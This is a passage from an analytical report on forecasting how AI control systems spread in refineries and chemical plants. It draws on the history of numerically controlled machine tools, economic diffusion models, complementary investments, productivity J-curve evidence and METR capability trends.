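Tani's method passes the test that Tchijov's failed. In 1988 Tani wrote that NC machines were probably about 10 percent of those installed in the United States, although the latest American inventory he had was five years old and showed 4.7 percent. The new inventory put the share at between 9.6 and 11 percent. He also argued that the American ceiling had to be well above 17.3 percent, and the new inventory is consistent with that.

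Tani's forecast for 2000 has not been scored against the actual outcome. Japan's trade ministry surveyed machines again in 1994, and Harada and Yonekawa (2000) used data from 12,388 plants in *ＮＣ工作機械の技術普及*, a study of how NC spread through Japanese industry. But they analysed which plants had any NC machine, not what share of machines were NC. The ministry's surveys also covered only the larger plants, so a survey in 2000 with the same coverage would have tested Tani's 40 percent forecast rather than his 30 percent one.

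UNIDO applied Tani's method to the United States and forecast that numerically controlled (NC) machines would make up 30 percent of installed machines in 2005. An installed share can't rise above the highest share of new installations, so the forecast's plausibility depends on NC's share of new machines, which American sources disagree about. Fravel puts NC at 21 percent of the cutting machines less than nine years old in 1989. If NC's share of purchases had levelled off near 21 percent, its installed share could not have reached 30 percent.

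The inventory totals suggest a much higher figure. The number of NC cutting machines rose by about 111,000 between the two inventories, while plants had only about 250,000 cutting machines less than five years old. If the whole increase came from these newer machines, more than 40 percent of them were NC. Perhaps plants also fitted NC controls to older machines, or the two inventories covered different plants. A forecaster who used only one of these sources would not have noticed the discrepancy.

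Another problem is that the method assumes one new machine replaces one old one. UNIDO estimates that plants use an NC turning centre three to five times as intensively as the conventional lathe it replaces. In France, NC machines were 12.7 percent of the installed stock but did an estimated 50 percent of machining operations, so the average NC machine would have done about seven times as much work as a conventional one. NC could take over most of the work even if its share of machines levelled off at a third. Even if Tchijov's 5.8 percent had been correct, it would have been a poor guide to how much work machinists had lost.

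### When the new technology is software

Unlike NC, most AI control software doesn't require a plant to replace its equipment. A refinery with a 15-year-old DCS can add a trained controller this year if the old system can supply the data and accept the set points. The 1/m limit then no longer applies. The pace depends instead on the number of projects that engineers can complete and managers approve.

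For such software, the case with five-year replacement is a better guide than the one with 20-year replacement, and adoption could be faster still. But putting a smaller m into Tani's formula isn't enough, because plants can now get AI control without replacing their control systems. Suppose an industry has 1,000 process units and replaces the control systems on 50 of them each year, and 40 percent of the new systems include AI control. Adoption then rises by 20 units a year, or 2 percentage points. If suppliers also add AI to 80 existing systems a year, the total is 100 units, or 10 points. A forecast based only on orders for new control systems would underestimate the growth by a factor of five.

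Software is also easier to abandon than machinery. A factory that has paid for an NC lathe will probably keep it for decades, whereas operators can switch off an AI controller, as they do with MPC, and may never switch it back on. If plants add AI to 100 units a year but drop a fifth of the AI controllers in use each year, the number in use levels off at 500, where additions equal losses. Half of the 1,000 units would then be without AI, even though all of them could use it, and a forecaster could not detect this ceiling from sales figures alone.

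Some AI will come built into new control devices, so plants will still get it only when they replace equipment. Suppose 60 percent of units could take add-on software now and the other 40 percent need a new control system first. With a 20-year replacement period, a quarter of the second group could adopt AI within five years, which raises the possible share from 60 to 70 percent. The two groups need separate curves, because in a single curve slow equipment replacement would look like reluctance to use AI.

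NC's high share of new machine tool purchases gave several years' warning that its share of all machine tools in use would rise. Add-on software spreads faster. A plant can go from ordering a system to using it within one or two years, so there may be no such warning. Early signals therefore have to come from before installation: signed orders, systems that still only advise operators, and the proportion of trials that end in routine use.

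The saturation level, K, should not be estimated from a fitted curve, because the public record has only two process plants where AI acts without prior approval, far fewer data points than those that misled Tchijov. A better starting point is to list the decisions operators make on a typical unit and count those that AI could profitably take over. Engineers will disagree about that count, so the forecast needs a low and a high value of K. For dates more than a few years away, the gap between the two results may well be the largest uncertainty in the forecast.

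## Adjusting for differences between firms

Under the logistic curve, every plant without AI is equally likely to adopt it next. But real plants differ greatly. A refinery with a huge energy bill could adopt AI control many years before a small paint factory, and one curve for both would describe neither well.

Economists have two main accounts of why firms adopt a technology at different times. In the contact account, a firm adopts after learning about the technology from a firm that already uses it. In the threshold account, each firm waits until its own gain exceeds the cost, even if it has known about the technology from the start. Either process can produce an S-shaped adoption curve.

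### How contact and thresholds each produce an S-curve

Young (2006), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, sets out the mathematics of both. If p is the share of firms that have adopted, the contact account gives:

growth in p per year = (λ × p + γ) × (1 − p)

λ measures how readily users pass the technology on, and γ measures how readily firms hear of it from outside sources such as advertising. If λ is 0.35 and γ is 0.01, adoption starts at 1 percentage point a year, reaches about 9 points a year when half of firms have adopted, and then slows as fewer non-adopters remain. If γ is zero, the formula becomes the logistic curve with a saturation level of 100 percent.

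The threshold account needs no communication between firms. Suppose 100 plants could each install an AI controller, which would be worth between $200,000 and $900,000 to them over its lifetime. Most of the plants are near the middle of that range. The cost starts at $850,000 and falls by $100,000 a year, and each plant buys as soon as its gain exceeds the cost:

| Year | Cost | Gain of the plants that now buy | New adopters | Total |
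|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $850,000 | $900,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | $750,000 | $800,000 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | $650,000 | $700,000 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 | $550,000 | $600,000 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | $450,000 | $500,000 | 25 | 75 |
| 6 | $350,000 | $400,000 | 15 | 90 |
| 7 | $250,000 | $300,000 | 8 | 98 |
| 8 | $150,000 | $200,000 | 2 | 100 |

Adoption follows an S shape, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, even though no manager has copied another. This happens because many plants have gains near the middle of the range, so each cut in cost around that level leads a large group to adopt at once.

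If the cost stopped falling at $550,000, adoption would stop at 50 plants, no matter how many success stories reached the other 50. The first four years of data would look the same either way, which is another reason not to estimate the saturation level from a fitted curve. Young points out that the threshold account can fit any rising curve unless the forecaster has separate evidence about gains or costs.

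Young also derives a test to distinguish between the accounts. It divides the share of remaining firms that adopt in a year by the share of all firms that have already adopted. If contact alone drives adoption, this ratio can't rise, however much firms differ. If firms' gains follow a bell curve and the cost falls steadily, the ratio does rise, but only after half the firms have adopted, which is far too late to help with AI.

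Early growth rates can offer a clue, because contact alone can't make percentage growth speed up. If the number of plants with AI control grew by 30 percent one year and 60 percent the next, something else, such as falling costs, probably contributed. With only a few dozen plants, though, chance could produce the same pattern.

### What the machine-tool surveys found

Karshenas and Stoneman, in *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects*, tested both accounts on 1,056 British engineering and metalworking plants, 267 of which adopted CNC machine tools between 1968 and 1980. They estimated how likely a plant without CNC was to adopt it at any given time. Larger plants were more likely to adopt, and adoption was more likely when the machines cost less or industry output was growing. These results fit the threshold account.

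The likelihood of adoption also rose steeply with time, even after Karshenas and Stoneman allowed for those influences. In one version of their model, it rose about sevenfold with each doubling of the time since CNC had become available. They interpret this as plants learning from earlier adopters. But CNC machines also became easier to use and more productive during the 1970s, which would have made adoption more likely even without such learning, and a price index may not capture those improvements. Karshenas and Stoneman call the lack of supply-side data the paper's major omission.

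Kelley and Brooks's *External Learning Opportunities and the Diffusion of Process Innovations to Small Firms* reports on an American survey of production managers at 1,015 plants in 21 industries, who answered between October 1986 and March 1987. Every plant used machine tools and could in principle have adopted programmable ones, but 57 percent had none. Two-thirds of the non-adopters thought a programmable machine would take too long to pay for itself, and only 18 percent planned to buy one in 1988 or 1989.

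That sounds like the threshold account, but fewer than a third of the firms that had bought no programmable machines in the previous five years had considered buying any. A manager who has never worked out the payback period can't be sure it is too long. Some of what looks like a high threshold may be habit or ignorance, which contact could change.

Kelley and Brooks then estimated how likely a plant was to have at least one programmable machine, depending on the size of its parent company and how its manager learned about new technology:

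| Employees in parent company | Written material only | Personal contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 18% | 65% |
| 20–99 | 29% | 77% |
| 100–499 | 42% | 83% |
| 500 or more | 94% | 99% |

The managers in the right-hand column relied on equipment vendors, trade-association meetings and engineers elsewhere, and had customers who gave them technical help. Contacts made the largest difference to small companies, which have few engineers of their own. Vendors, meetings and customers had significant effects by themselves, but informal conversation with outside engineers, the channel closest to the simple contact account, did not. Some managers may also have called vendors because they already wanted to buy a machine, so the table probably overstates what contacts alone would achieve.

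Adoption also differed greatly by plant size in the 1993 US survey. Little and Triest report that 18.3 percent of plants with 20 to 99 employees used at least five of the 17 advanced technologies, compared with 50.3 percent of those with 100 to 499 and 80.2 percent of those with 500 or more. The shares using at least one technology were much closer, at 69.1 percent of the smallest plants and 90.6 percent of the largest.

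The two American studies differ on whether company size or plant size matters more. Little and Triest found that company size had little effect once they allowed for the number of employees at the plant. Kelley and Brooks found that company size mattered far more than the number of machine tools at the plant, but their model did not include the plant's workforce, so the effect of company size may partly reflect the effect of workforce size. The answer affects forecasts for small plants that belong to large chemical companies. Head-office engineers could bring AI control to those plants early if company size matters more, but if plant size does, each plant will wait until AI control pays at that site.

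Little and Triest also used data on 6,214 plants to measure the effect of nearby users. In regions where plants used 10 percent more technologies on average in 1988, a typical plant added about 2.3 percent more technologies over the next five years. The figure fell to about 1 percent after they adjusted for plant and regional characteristics, including how many adults had finished high school. When they looked at technologies separately, most of the remaining effects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

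Neighbours therefore seem to explain much less than size does. Contact may work differently in process industries, where a refinery engineer probably learns more from a control supplier or a user association such as NAMUR than from a neighbouring factory.

There is some evidence that contact between firms helps AI spread. Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, trained a language model to identify AI adopters from company websites in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They used the links between the websites of 380,805 firms to map the firms' connections. Adopters were highly clustered, and firms with strong links to sources of AI knowledge were more likely to have adopted AI.

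Firms with similar needs tend to settle near each other and do business together, so clustering among adopters doesn't prove that they learned from each other. The measure of adoption is also a poor fit for process control. A firm counted as an adopter if its website described AI as a core part of its products or processes. That would include many software companies but miss a chemical plant that uses a trained controller and doesn't mention it on its website.

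### Owning a technology and using it

A firm that has adopted a technology may use it for very little of its work. *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology* (Battisti and Stoneman, 2003) studied computer numerical control (CNC) in British metalworking and engineering. It found that many years after a technology first appears, most firms in an industry may use it, but for only a small part of the industry's output. For example, if 60 percent of equally large firms each use CNC for 20 percent of their work, only 12 percent of the industry's work is done with CNC. Use within firms tended to lag behind the spread between firms at every stage.

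In *The intra-firm diffusion of new process technologies* (2005), Battisti and Stoneman found that British data were consistent with profitability explaining how far each firm extended its use of CNC. The threshold may therefore apply to each job as well as to each firm. An AI controller might be profitable on a column that uses a lot of steam but not on the storage tank beside it.

Large sites have more process units, which alone would make them look like early adopters. Suppose an AI controller would be profitable on 5 percent of units, scattered at random. A site with one unit has a 5 percent chance of having a use for AI, while a site with 20 units has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20). Large sites would adopt far more often by the "any use" measure, but AI would control an average of 5 percent of units at both. A forecaster who used the gap in adoption rates from a survey to estimate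 the share of units under AI control would therefore overestimate that share at large sites.

### Dividing process plants into groups

The machine-tool surveys give some evidence of which differences matter, but a forecaster needs separate estimates for process plants. Size matters mainly because engineering a controller costs about the same for a large unit as for a small one. Suppose AI control costs $400,000 to install and saves 1 percent of a unit's energy bill. A unit that spends $30 million a year on energy would save $300,000 a year and recover the cost in 16 months, while one that spends $2 million would save $20,000 a year and need 20 years.

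If both owners require a three-year payback, the small unit's owner will wait until the cost falls to $60,000. With costs halving every four years, that would take about 11 years.

The largest plants won't always adopt AI first, though, because they often already have MPC, which leaves less for AI to improve. The best early candidates are units that are expensive to run and still need frequent manual adjustment, as the column at ENEOS Materials did.

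*Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that firm size also predicted adoption of a range of AI and related technologies in Denmark, as did digital infrastructure. Its data cover AI used anywhere in a business, not just in process control.

The age of the control system affects whether a plant can install AI. The OECD working paper *Digital Technology Diffusion in the Age of AI* finds that advanced digital technologies tend to build on simpler ones, just as add-on AI builds on the existing control system.

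A plant's age is a poor substitute for the age of its controls. In the 1993 survey, 36.7 percent of plants more than 30 years old used at least five advanced technologies, compared with 23.4 percent of plants less than five years old. But when Little and Triest compared otherwise similar plants, those over 30 had added about 21 percent fewer technologies since 1988 than those aged 5 to 15. An old plant may have modern controls, so a forecaster should ask when the company last replaced its control system.

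Continuous plants suit trained controllers because they run under similar conditions for months. Batch plants make one lot at a time and may change products every few days, so a controller has to learn many recipes. Batch plants also have more start-ups, cleaning steps and written procedures, which could make them attractive to suppliers of language-model agents.

The history of programmable machine tools is a reason for caution about adjusting for differences between firms. Many writers expected these tools to appeal most to factories that made many different parts in small lots, because changing a program is cheaper than resetting a machine. Kelley and Brooks found no significant difference in adoption between those factories and others.

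Adoption costs more at a plant that handles flammable or toxic materials, because the plant needs more testing before it lets an AI system act. But the hazard doesn't rule adoption out, since the two known process plants where AI acts without prior approval handle butadiene and natural gas, which are both flammable.

Managers of hazardous plants may also want to see a long safety record at other plants. Young models this by counting how long each user has run the technology as well as how many users there are. If a manager wants to see 100 controller-years without an accident, ten controllers will take ten years to reach that total, and 40 will take two and a half. In this model, adoption slows after the first enthusiasts buy, while the record builds up. A lull after the first few plants adopt AI control is therefore weak evidence that it has failed.

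Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI use across 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Adoption was lower where more firms reported poor data, missing expertise or incompatible systems, and higher where firms had invested more in IT skills and organization. It was also lower where more of the workforce was under 25 or over 50.

These patterns may not carry over to control rooms. A plant that can't replace its retiring operators has a strong reason to adopt AI, even though its workforce is older. Both known process plants are also outside the EU, in Japan and Saudi Arabia. For now, a plant's country is a better reason to widen a forecast's range than to move its date.

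Four groups cover most of these differences:

| Group | Likely first use of AI control | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Large continuous plants with modern control systems | Trained controllers on units that operators still adjust by hand | MPC already captures much of the gain |
| Large continuous plants with old control systems | Advice, then set points after an upgrade | Connecting AI to old equipment |
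| Small continuous plants | AI that suppliers build into packaged equipment | Engineering cost for each unit |
| Batch plants that change products often | Agents that help with recipes and procedures | New tests for each product |

Dividing each of the four groups by two hazard levels and five regions would give 40 groups, with only two known plants to put in them. It is more practical to keep the four groups and delay the start date for hazardous sites by a stated number of years, which others can dispute.

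### When a few large sites hold most of the danger

Suppose an industry has 100 plants, all of which will eventually adopt AI control. Adoption in each group follows a logistic curve that doubles every two years at first, but the groups reach the halfway mark at different times:

| Group | Number of plants | Share of the industry's hazardous material | Half have adopted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 70% | Year 8 |
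| Medium | 30 | 25% | Year 14 |
| Small | 60 | 5% | Year 22 |

In year 8, about 9 percent of the plants have adopted AI control, but they hold 38 percent of the hazardous material. The share of plants that have adopted doesn't reach 38 percent until the middle of year 16. A regulator who used the share of plants to estimate the share of hazardous material at sites with AI control would recognize that it had reached 38 percent more than eight years late.

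Fitting one curve to the whole industry also underestimates how fast each group adopts. Each of the three groups takes between 12 and 13 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, but the industry as a whole takes about 18, because the small plants are only starting when the large ones have nearly finished.

Output can be as concentrated as hazardous material, and the same calculation works for it with output shares in the third column. The largest sites aren't always the most hazardous, since a small batch plant may run a dangerous reaction and a large plant may make something harmless. If safety reviews delayed AI control at the most hazardous sites until after the rest, the average would overstate how much hazardous material was at sites with AI control. A forecaster therefore needs to list the largest and most hazardous sites and estimate, for each one, when AI will start to act there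 and which decisions it will control.

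## Adjusting for investments that must come first

A plant that has bought an AI controller may still be years away from letting it make control decisions. The controller needs working valves, accurate measurements and staff who can take over if it fails. Economists call spending on these things complementary investment, because the technology doesn't pay off without it. A forecast that assumes plants can use AI as soon as the software is good enough will be too early for every plant that still has to make these investments.

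### What a plant needs before AI can act

Few AI projects have published their timetables, so most of the evidence on how long the work takes comes from model predictive control (MPC), which also needs a model of the plant.

Engineers start with the sensors and valves. *MPC*, a guide to industrial practice by Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, says that checks before an MPC project typically find sticking or wrongly sized valves, faulty instruments and badly placed sensors. The plant has to fix these before collecting data for the model, or the model will describe the faults as well as the process. Some repairs take an afternoon, but others have to wait for a maintenance shutdown, which may be years away at a refinery. At the plants in Honeywell's survey, operators had switched many controllers to manual because of operating problems, so the list of repairs could be long.

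The next requirement is clean data. A well-run plant keeps its conditions steady, so years of records may contain little about what happens when a valve moves. Engineers therefore run a plant test, moving each input on purpose and recording the response. According to Control Global's *Quicker plant testing and modeling*, an automated test of 21 inputs at the Mandan refinery in North Dakota took four days, plus one day to build the model. Earlier tests there had taken 21 days, not counting modelling. But no plant can safely stage a serious fault to collect data on it, and CISA warns that rare safety-related cases are difficult to capture.

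Training a controller with reinforcement learning also requires a simulator, because it takes far more trial and error than a running plant can allow. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) makes this point about chemical plants and adds that detailed simulators are often too slow to generate enough training data.

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) suggests training on historical plant data instead of in a simulator, which works only if the data is varied enough. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on a real deployment at a research factory and predicts further technical, organizational and economic difficulties in production plants. A language-model agent may not need a simulator for training, but engineers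 still need somewhere to test it.

Connecting the AI to the control system used to be a large job in itself. Yokogawa's *Advanced Process Control for the Process Industry* credits open interfaces with eliminating months of engineering work per MPC project. Older equipment can still be hard to connect because much of it lacks standard data formats. The connection must also let ordinary controllers or operators take over when the AI stops.

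Operators need to know what the AI is doing and how to check it. CISA recommends teaching them to compare the AI's output with other evidence, such as a separate sensor or a machine's vibration, and it also recommends keeping up their manual skills. In an MPC project, operators begin training on the live controller while engineers are still adjusting it. At ENEOS Materials, the six months of advice served a similar purpose.

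A safety review records what the AI may change, how it could fail and how the plant would return to ordinary control. CISA advises owners to cover these failures in their existing safety and emergency procedures, and to test the system away from the live plant first. The review has no standard duration. It will probably take longer for a reactor than for a cooling tower, and legal duties may lengthen it.

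Finally, somebody has to maintain the model. Forbes and colleagues describe a schedule for MPC in which operations staff check the controllers daily or weekly, engineers monthly or quarterly, and managers once or twice every six months. The person who updates a model is often not an expert. Maintenance continues for as long as the controller is in use, but a plant needs the staff and budget for it before starting.

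The cost of these investments is even less certain than the time they take. *Checking In on the AI Revolution* (2026), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), puts the cost of some company-wide deployments at more than a million dollars, not counting integration, training or downtime. That figure is little help in estimating the cost for a single column.

### Which steps have to wait for others

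Much of the work can overlap:

| Prerequisite | Earliest start | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Repair sensors and valves | Now | The next shutdown |
| Connect the control system | Now | Replacement of an old control system |
| Collect test data | After the repairs | Production schedules |
| Build a simulator | Now, from physics and design records | Test data to check it against |
| Train operators | Now, for the basics | A working controller to practise on |
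| Review safety | When engineers decide what the AI may change | The final design and test results |
| Maintain the model | When the controller starts | Staff and budget |

The longest sequence usually runs from repairs through data, modelling and testing to supervised operation. Darby and colleagues say that plant testing and modelling often take more than half of an MPC project's time. If they take six months of a 12-month project, making them five times faster would shorten the project to 7.2 months, and even doing them instantly would leave six.

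A plant that has already done the preparation can move quickly. Yokogawa and the Turkish refiner Tupras, which had used Yokogawa's earlier products for eight years, ran a pilot of a new advanced-control platform on one distillation column in about two months. By contrast, the first AI project at ENEOS Materials took 17 months to reach closed-loop control. The two technologies differ, so preparation explains only part of the gap, but treating the Turkish pilot as typical would mean assuming that every plant has Tupras's eight years of experience.

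Preparation at one site can also help the next. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* reports that Evonik and the automation supplier Siemens want to test their system at one of several similar plants that Evonik operates around the world. A second plant could reuse much of the simulator and safety analysis, though it would still have to repair its own valves.

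### The productivity J-curve

Preparation can lower a plant's measured productivity before raising it. Suppose 100 employees produce 1,000 tonnes a day, and the manager assigns five of them to build a simulator and clean up data. Output falls to 950 tonnes. Measured output per employee drops by 5 percent, but the production figures leave out the value of what those five people are building. If the finished system later raises output to 1,050 tonnes with the same 100 employees, measured productivity is 5 percent above where it started.

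When firms adopt a broadly useful technology, measured productivity dips and then rises past its starting point, roughly like the letter J. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) attribute this pattern to measurement error. Firms spend money and labour on training, new procedures and software, which the usual statistics mostly fail to count as investment. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later, when the uncounted investments begin to raise output. With electricity, the process took a generation because factories had to change their layouts to benefit from it.

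The uncounted investment can be large. The 2021 version of *The Productivity J-Curve* estimated that counting such investment related to computer hardware and software would put US productivity 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017.

A plant can also suffer real losses. It may make more off-specification product while engineers adjust a new controller, or operators may keep extra stock in case the controller fails. Managers who see only these early losses may cancel the project, and managers at neighbouring plants may decide to wait.

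### What happened in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve in individual businesses, using two US Census Bureau datasets. One covers about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021. The other covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms, with their AI use in 2017, their performance in 2012 and 2017, and the growth of surviving firms to 2021.

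The 2021 survey defined AI as a system that can learn about its environment and then make predictions, recommendations or decisions. It asked about uses such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, and about technologies such as machine vision. By this definition, 22.8 percent of plants used some AI. The economists combined the answers into an index of AI use and compared businesses one standard deviation apart on it, a sizeable but not extreme difference.

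They estimated the early effect on productivity in three ways:

| Comparison | Productivity with more AI |
|---|---|
| Otherwise similar plants in 2021 | 1.33% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise | About 44% lower |

Productivity here means output relative to labour, equipment and other inputs. Comparing similar plants could understate the loss, because well-managed plants tend to be more productive and may also adopt more AI. Comparing each firm with itself over time removes the effect of differences between firms that don't change, but it assumes that almost no firm used AI in 2012.

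The third method uses a survey question about obstacles to AI. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise used slightly more AI than the others. If that answer has no other connection with productivity, any difference in productivity between the two groups must come from AI. For output per worker, the calculation on a logarithmic scale is:

effect of AI = difference in output per worker / difference in AI use = −0.064 / 0.083 ≈ −0.77

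The estimated loss is about 54 percent, or 44 percent after accounting for equipment. The gap between the two groups was only about 6 percent, but their AI use differed by only a twelfth of a standard deviation. The method divides the gap by that difference, which makes the effect about 12 times as large.

A small flaw in the assumption would grow by the same factor. About 88 percent of managers did not name a lack of expertise, and most of their plants used no AI. Perhaps the managers who did name it had thought harder about AI and also ran better plants. McElheran and colleagues checked two groups in which the answer did not predict AI use, and found no significant productivity gap in either. This is somewhat reassuring, but the margins of error in both groups are wide enough to include a 6 percent gap.

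The 44 percent estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent range of roughly 13 to 65 percent. MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* reports that an earlier version of the study put the loss at around 60 percentage points. McElheran and colleagues apply the 44 percent estimate only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on having the expertise, about 3 percent of the sample. Those plants were 60 percent less likely than average to be highly digitalized. A loss of 1 or 2 percent is a better guess for a typical adopter, and the 44 percent estimate is a warning about adopting AI without preparation.

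Estimates from the third method also showed signs of costly adjustment. More AI use increased stocks of half-finished goods by $2.9 million and the number of robots by about half, while employment fell by about 43 percent. Profits fell by $11.3 million, roughly the average plant's profit. The sizes of these effects are as doubtful as the 44 percent figure, but their directions make sense for factories reorganizing production.

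Later results were better. Among firms that survived to 2021, those with more AI in 2017 had 0.8 percent more employment growth over the four years, 0.5 percent more sales growth and 0.3 percent more growth in output per worker. That last gain is much smaller than the earlier loss of about 2 percent, although the two measures aren't identical. The survivors may have been stronger firms to begin with. The data show growth after the dip, but not when, or whether, the average adopter recovered what it had lost.

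Older businesses lost the most. When each firm is compared with itself over time, the estimated effect changes from a gain to a loss at an age of about 13 years. Plants more than 25 years old also gave up some established management practices after adopting AI. Fewer of their frontline employees reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets.

This change accounts for about a third of the old plants' productivity loss when losses are measured on the logarithmic scale, where they add (0.40 / 1.13). The April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* reports the same share. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the loss to the change by dividing a 32 percent loss by a 68 percent loss, but percentage losses multiply rather than add. Either way, a refinery that stops its shift meetings because the AI now monitors the process could lose knowledge that the AI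 doesn't have.

Plants with continuous-flow production had a smaller estimated loss, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is mildly encouraging for refineries and chemical plants, although the survey category also includes some factories that are very different from refineries.

None of these data cover AI agents. The later survey describes 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and most of the AI it counted did not control a process. The dip may therefore be much larger or smaller for an agent that chooses set points. The reasons for a dip still apply, because an agent also needs good measurements, new procedures and staff who understand it.

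The dip delays adoption by lengthening the payback period. In the earlier example, AI control cost a large unit $400,000 and saved $300,000 a year. If repairs and a simulator add $500,000 and the first year brings no savings, the payback period becomes four years. An owner who requires payback within three years will wait, even though the AI itself costs and saves the same as before.

### How the slowest prerequisite sets the date

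Suppose a capable AI controller is on sale today. A refinery needs a new control system, which will take three years, mostly spent waiting for a shutdown. It also needs a reliable simulator and people to maintain it, which will take four years. The starting date depends on how the two jobs overlap:

| Order of work | Calculation | AI can start |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator after the control system | 3 + 4 | Year 7 |
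| Simulator begins after one year | The larger of 3 and 1 + 4 | Year 5 |
| Both begin now | The larger of 3 and 4 | Year 4 |

The general rule is:

starting date = the later of (date the AI is ready) and (date the longest sequence of preparation ends)

If the AI were not ready until year 3, none of the dates in the table would change. If it were not ready until year 5, the refinery that did both jobs at once would wait a year for it, while the one that did them in sequence would still start in year 7.

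If both jobs begin now, installing the control system in one year instead of three doesn't bring the start forward, because the simulator still takes four. Cutting the simulator work from four years to two brings the start forward by only one year, because the control system still takes three. If one job must finish before the other begins, each year saved on either job brings the start forward by a year.

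Jobs that could in theory run in parallel may have to be done one after the other. If the same three engineers have to install the control system and build the simulator, the refinery will need closer to seven years than four. Forbes and colleagues say expert MPC staff are increasingly scarce, so such delays could be common.

Uncertainty also pushes the date back. Suppose two parallel jobs are each equally likely to take two years or four. Each takes three years on average, but both finish in two years only a quarter of the time, so the average wait for the pair is 3.5 years (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 4). With seven such jobs, the average wait is almost four years. A schedule based on each job's average length will usually be too short.

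Early in an industry's adoption curve, a delay of a few years makes a large difference. If adoption doubles every two years, a three-year delay at every plant reduces the adoption share at any given date by a factor of about 2.8.

But a forecaster has to avoid counting the same delay twice. Plants that installed MPC also had to repair valves, run tests and train operators, so MPC's historical growth rate already includes the time for that work. Adding four years of preparation to a forecast based on that rate would put adoption too late. An extra delay is justified only if the agents need work that MPC didn't, such as a longer safety review, or if the forecast is for one named site.

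### Telling a bottleneck from an excuse

Managers may cite a prerequisite because it prevents adoption or because it is an easy excuse for doing nothing. In the 2021 survey, 43 percent of plant managers cited cost as a barrier to AI, 28 percent a lack of suitable uses, 12 percent a lack of expertise, 9 percent employee attitudes and 1 percent uncertainty about regulation. Regulation would probably matter more for AI that controls a reactor than for AI that forecasts sales. Cost was also the leading barrier in Schneider Electric's survey of energy and chemical executives, where 27 percent cited resistance to organizational change.

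Such answers don't show what would happen if the barrier disappeared. Some respondents may cite cost without having considered a purchase, as with the machine-shop managers in Kelley and Brooks's survey. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict its use of AI. They took this as a sign that organizational readiness is a key barrier.

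One way to test whether a missing investment is delaying AI is to ask whether the AI could start sooner with it in place. If a refinery blames its old control system but also has nobody to maintain a model, replacing the control system alone wouldn't let the AI start sooner. A plant that says its data are too poor for AI, but has no budget, deadline or person responsible for improving them, probably has other reasons for waiting. Its claim is even weaker if it already runs model predictive control successfully on the same measurements.

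Another test is whether similar plants have managed without the item. Darby and colleagues treat plant testing and the modelling that follows as the most important steps in an MPC project. Yet *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Distillation Model-Predictive Control Projects* describes successful projects in the United States and Britain, including some for BP, that relied on physical knowledge of the process and needed little or no plant testing. Lengthy tests were therefore not essential for those distillation units, because engineers understand the physics well. A reactor with poorly understood chemistry might still need them. AI agents could remove other steps if they can do some of the preparation.

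Reluctance to change can also be reasonable. According to MIT Sloan, McElheran thinks inertia and the cost of adjustment are perhaps the biggest barriers to AI, and that both exist for good reasons. The manager of a 40-year-old plant who wants to see results elsewhere first may be judging the risk correctly, given the losses at older plants.

The safety review needs different treatment because a plant could physically start the AI without one. If a step counted as necessary only when no company had managed without it, a single reckless company would make the review look unnecessary. A forecast should include the time a competent review takes, and count the review as a bottleneck whenever the rest of the preparation finishes first.

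## Judging whether AI agents will spread faster than earlier automation

Use of model predictive control (MPC) doubled in four years in the late 1990s. AI agents might spread much faster, because they are improving quickly and could do some of the engineering that each new controller requires. They might also spread more slowly, because the people running a plant have to trust them in situations that rarely occur. A forecaster can weigh these arguments by working out whether each one changes the forecast's start date, growth rate, replacement period or saturation level.

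Plants can add AI as software without replacing their control systems, which is a common argument for fast adoption. A forecast for those plants therefore doesn't need to include a replacement period. But MPC was also software added to existing controls, so this is no reason to expect AI to spread faster than MPC did. A forecast based on MPC's growth rate already includes this advantage.

The other argument for faster adoption is that retiring operators will leave gaps for AI to fill. A plant that can't staff a shift has a stronger reason to try AI than one that only wants to save steam, so a shortage could lead it to start sooner. But experienced operators can also tell whether an AI's moves make sense, as the veterans did at ENEOS Materials, and a plant that waits until they have left may need longer to trust the system. It is safer to adjust the expected start date for individual plants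 with a known shortage than for the whole industry.

### How fast the models are improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If that pace held for four years, the time MPC took to double, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 10,000.

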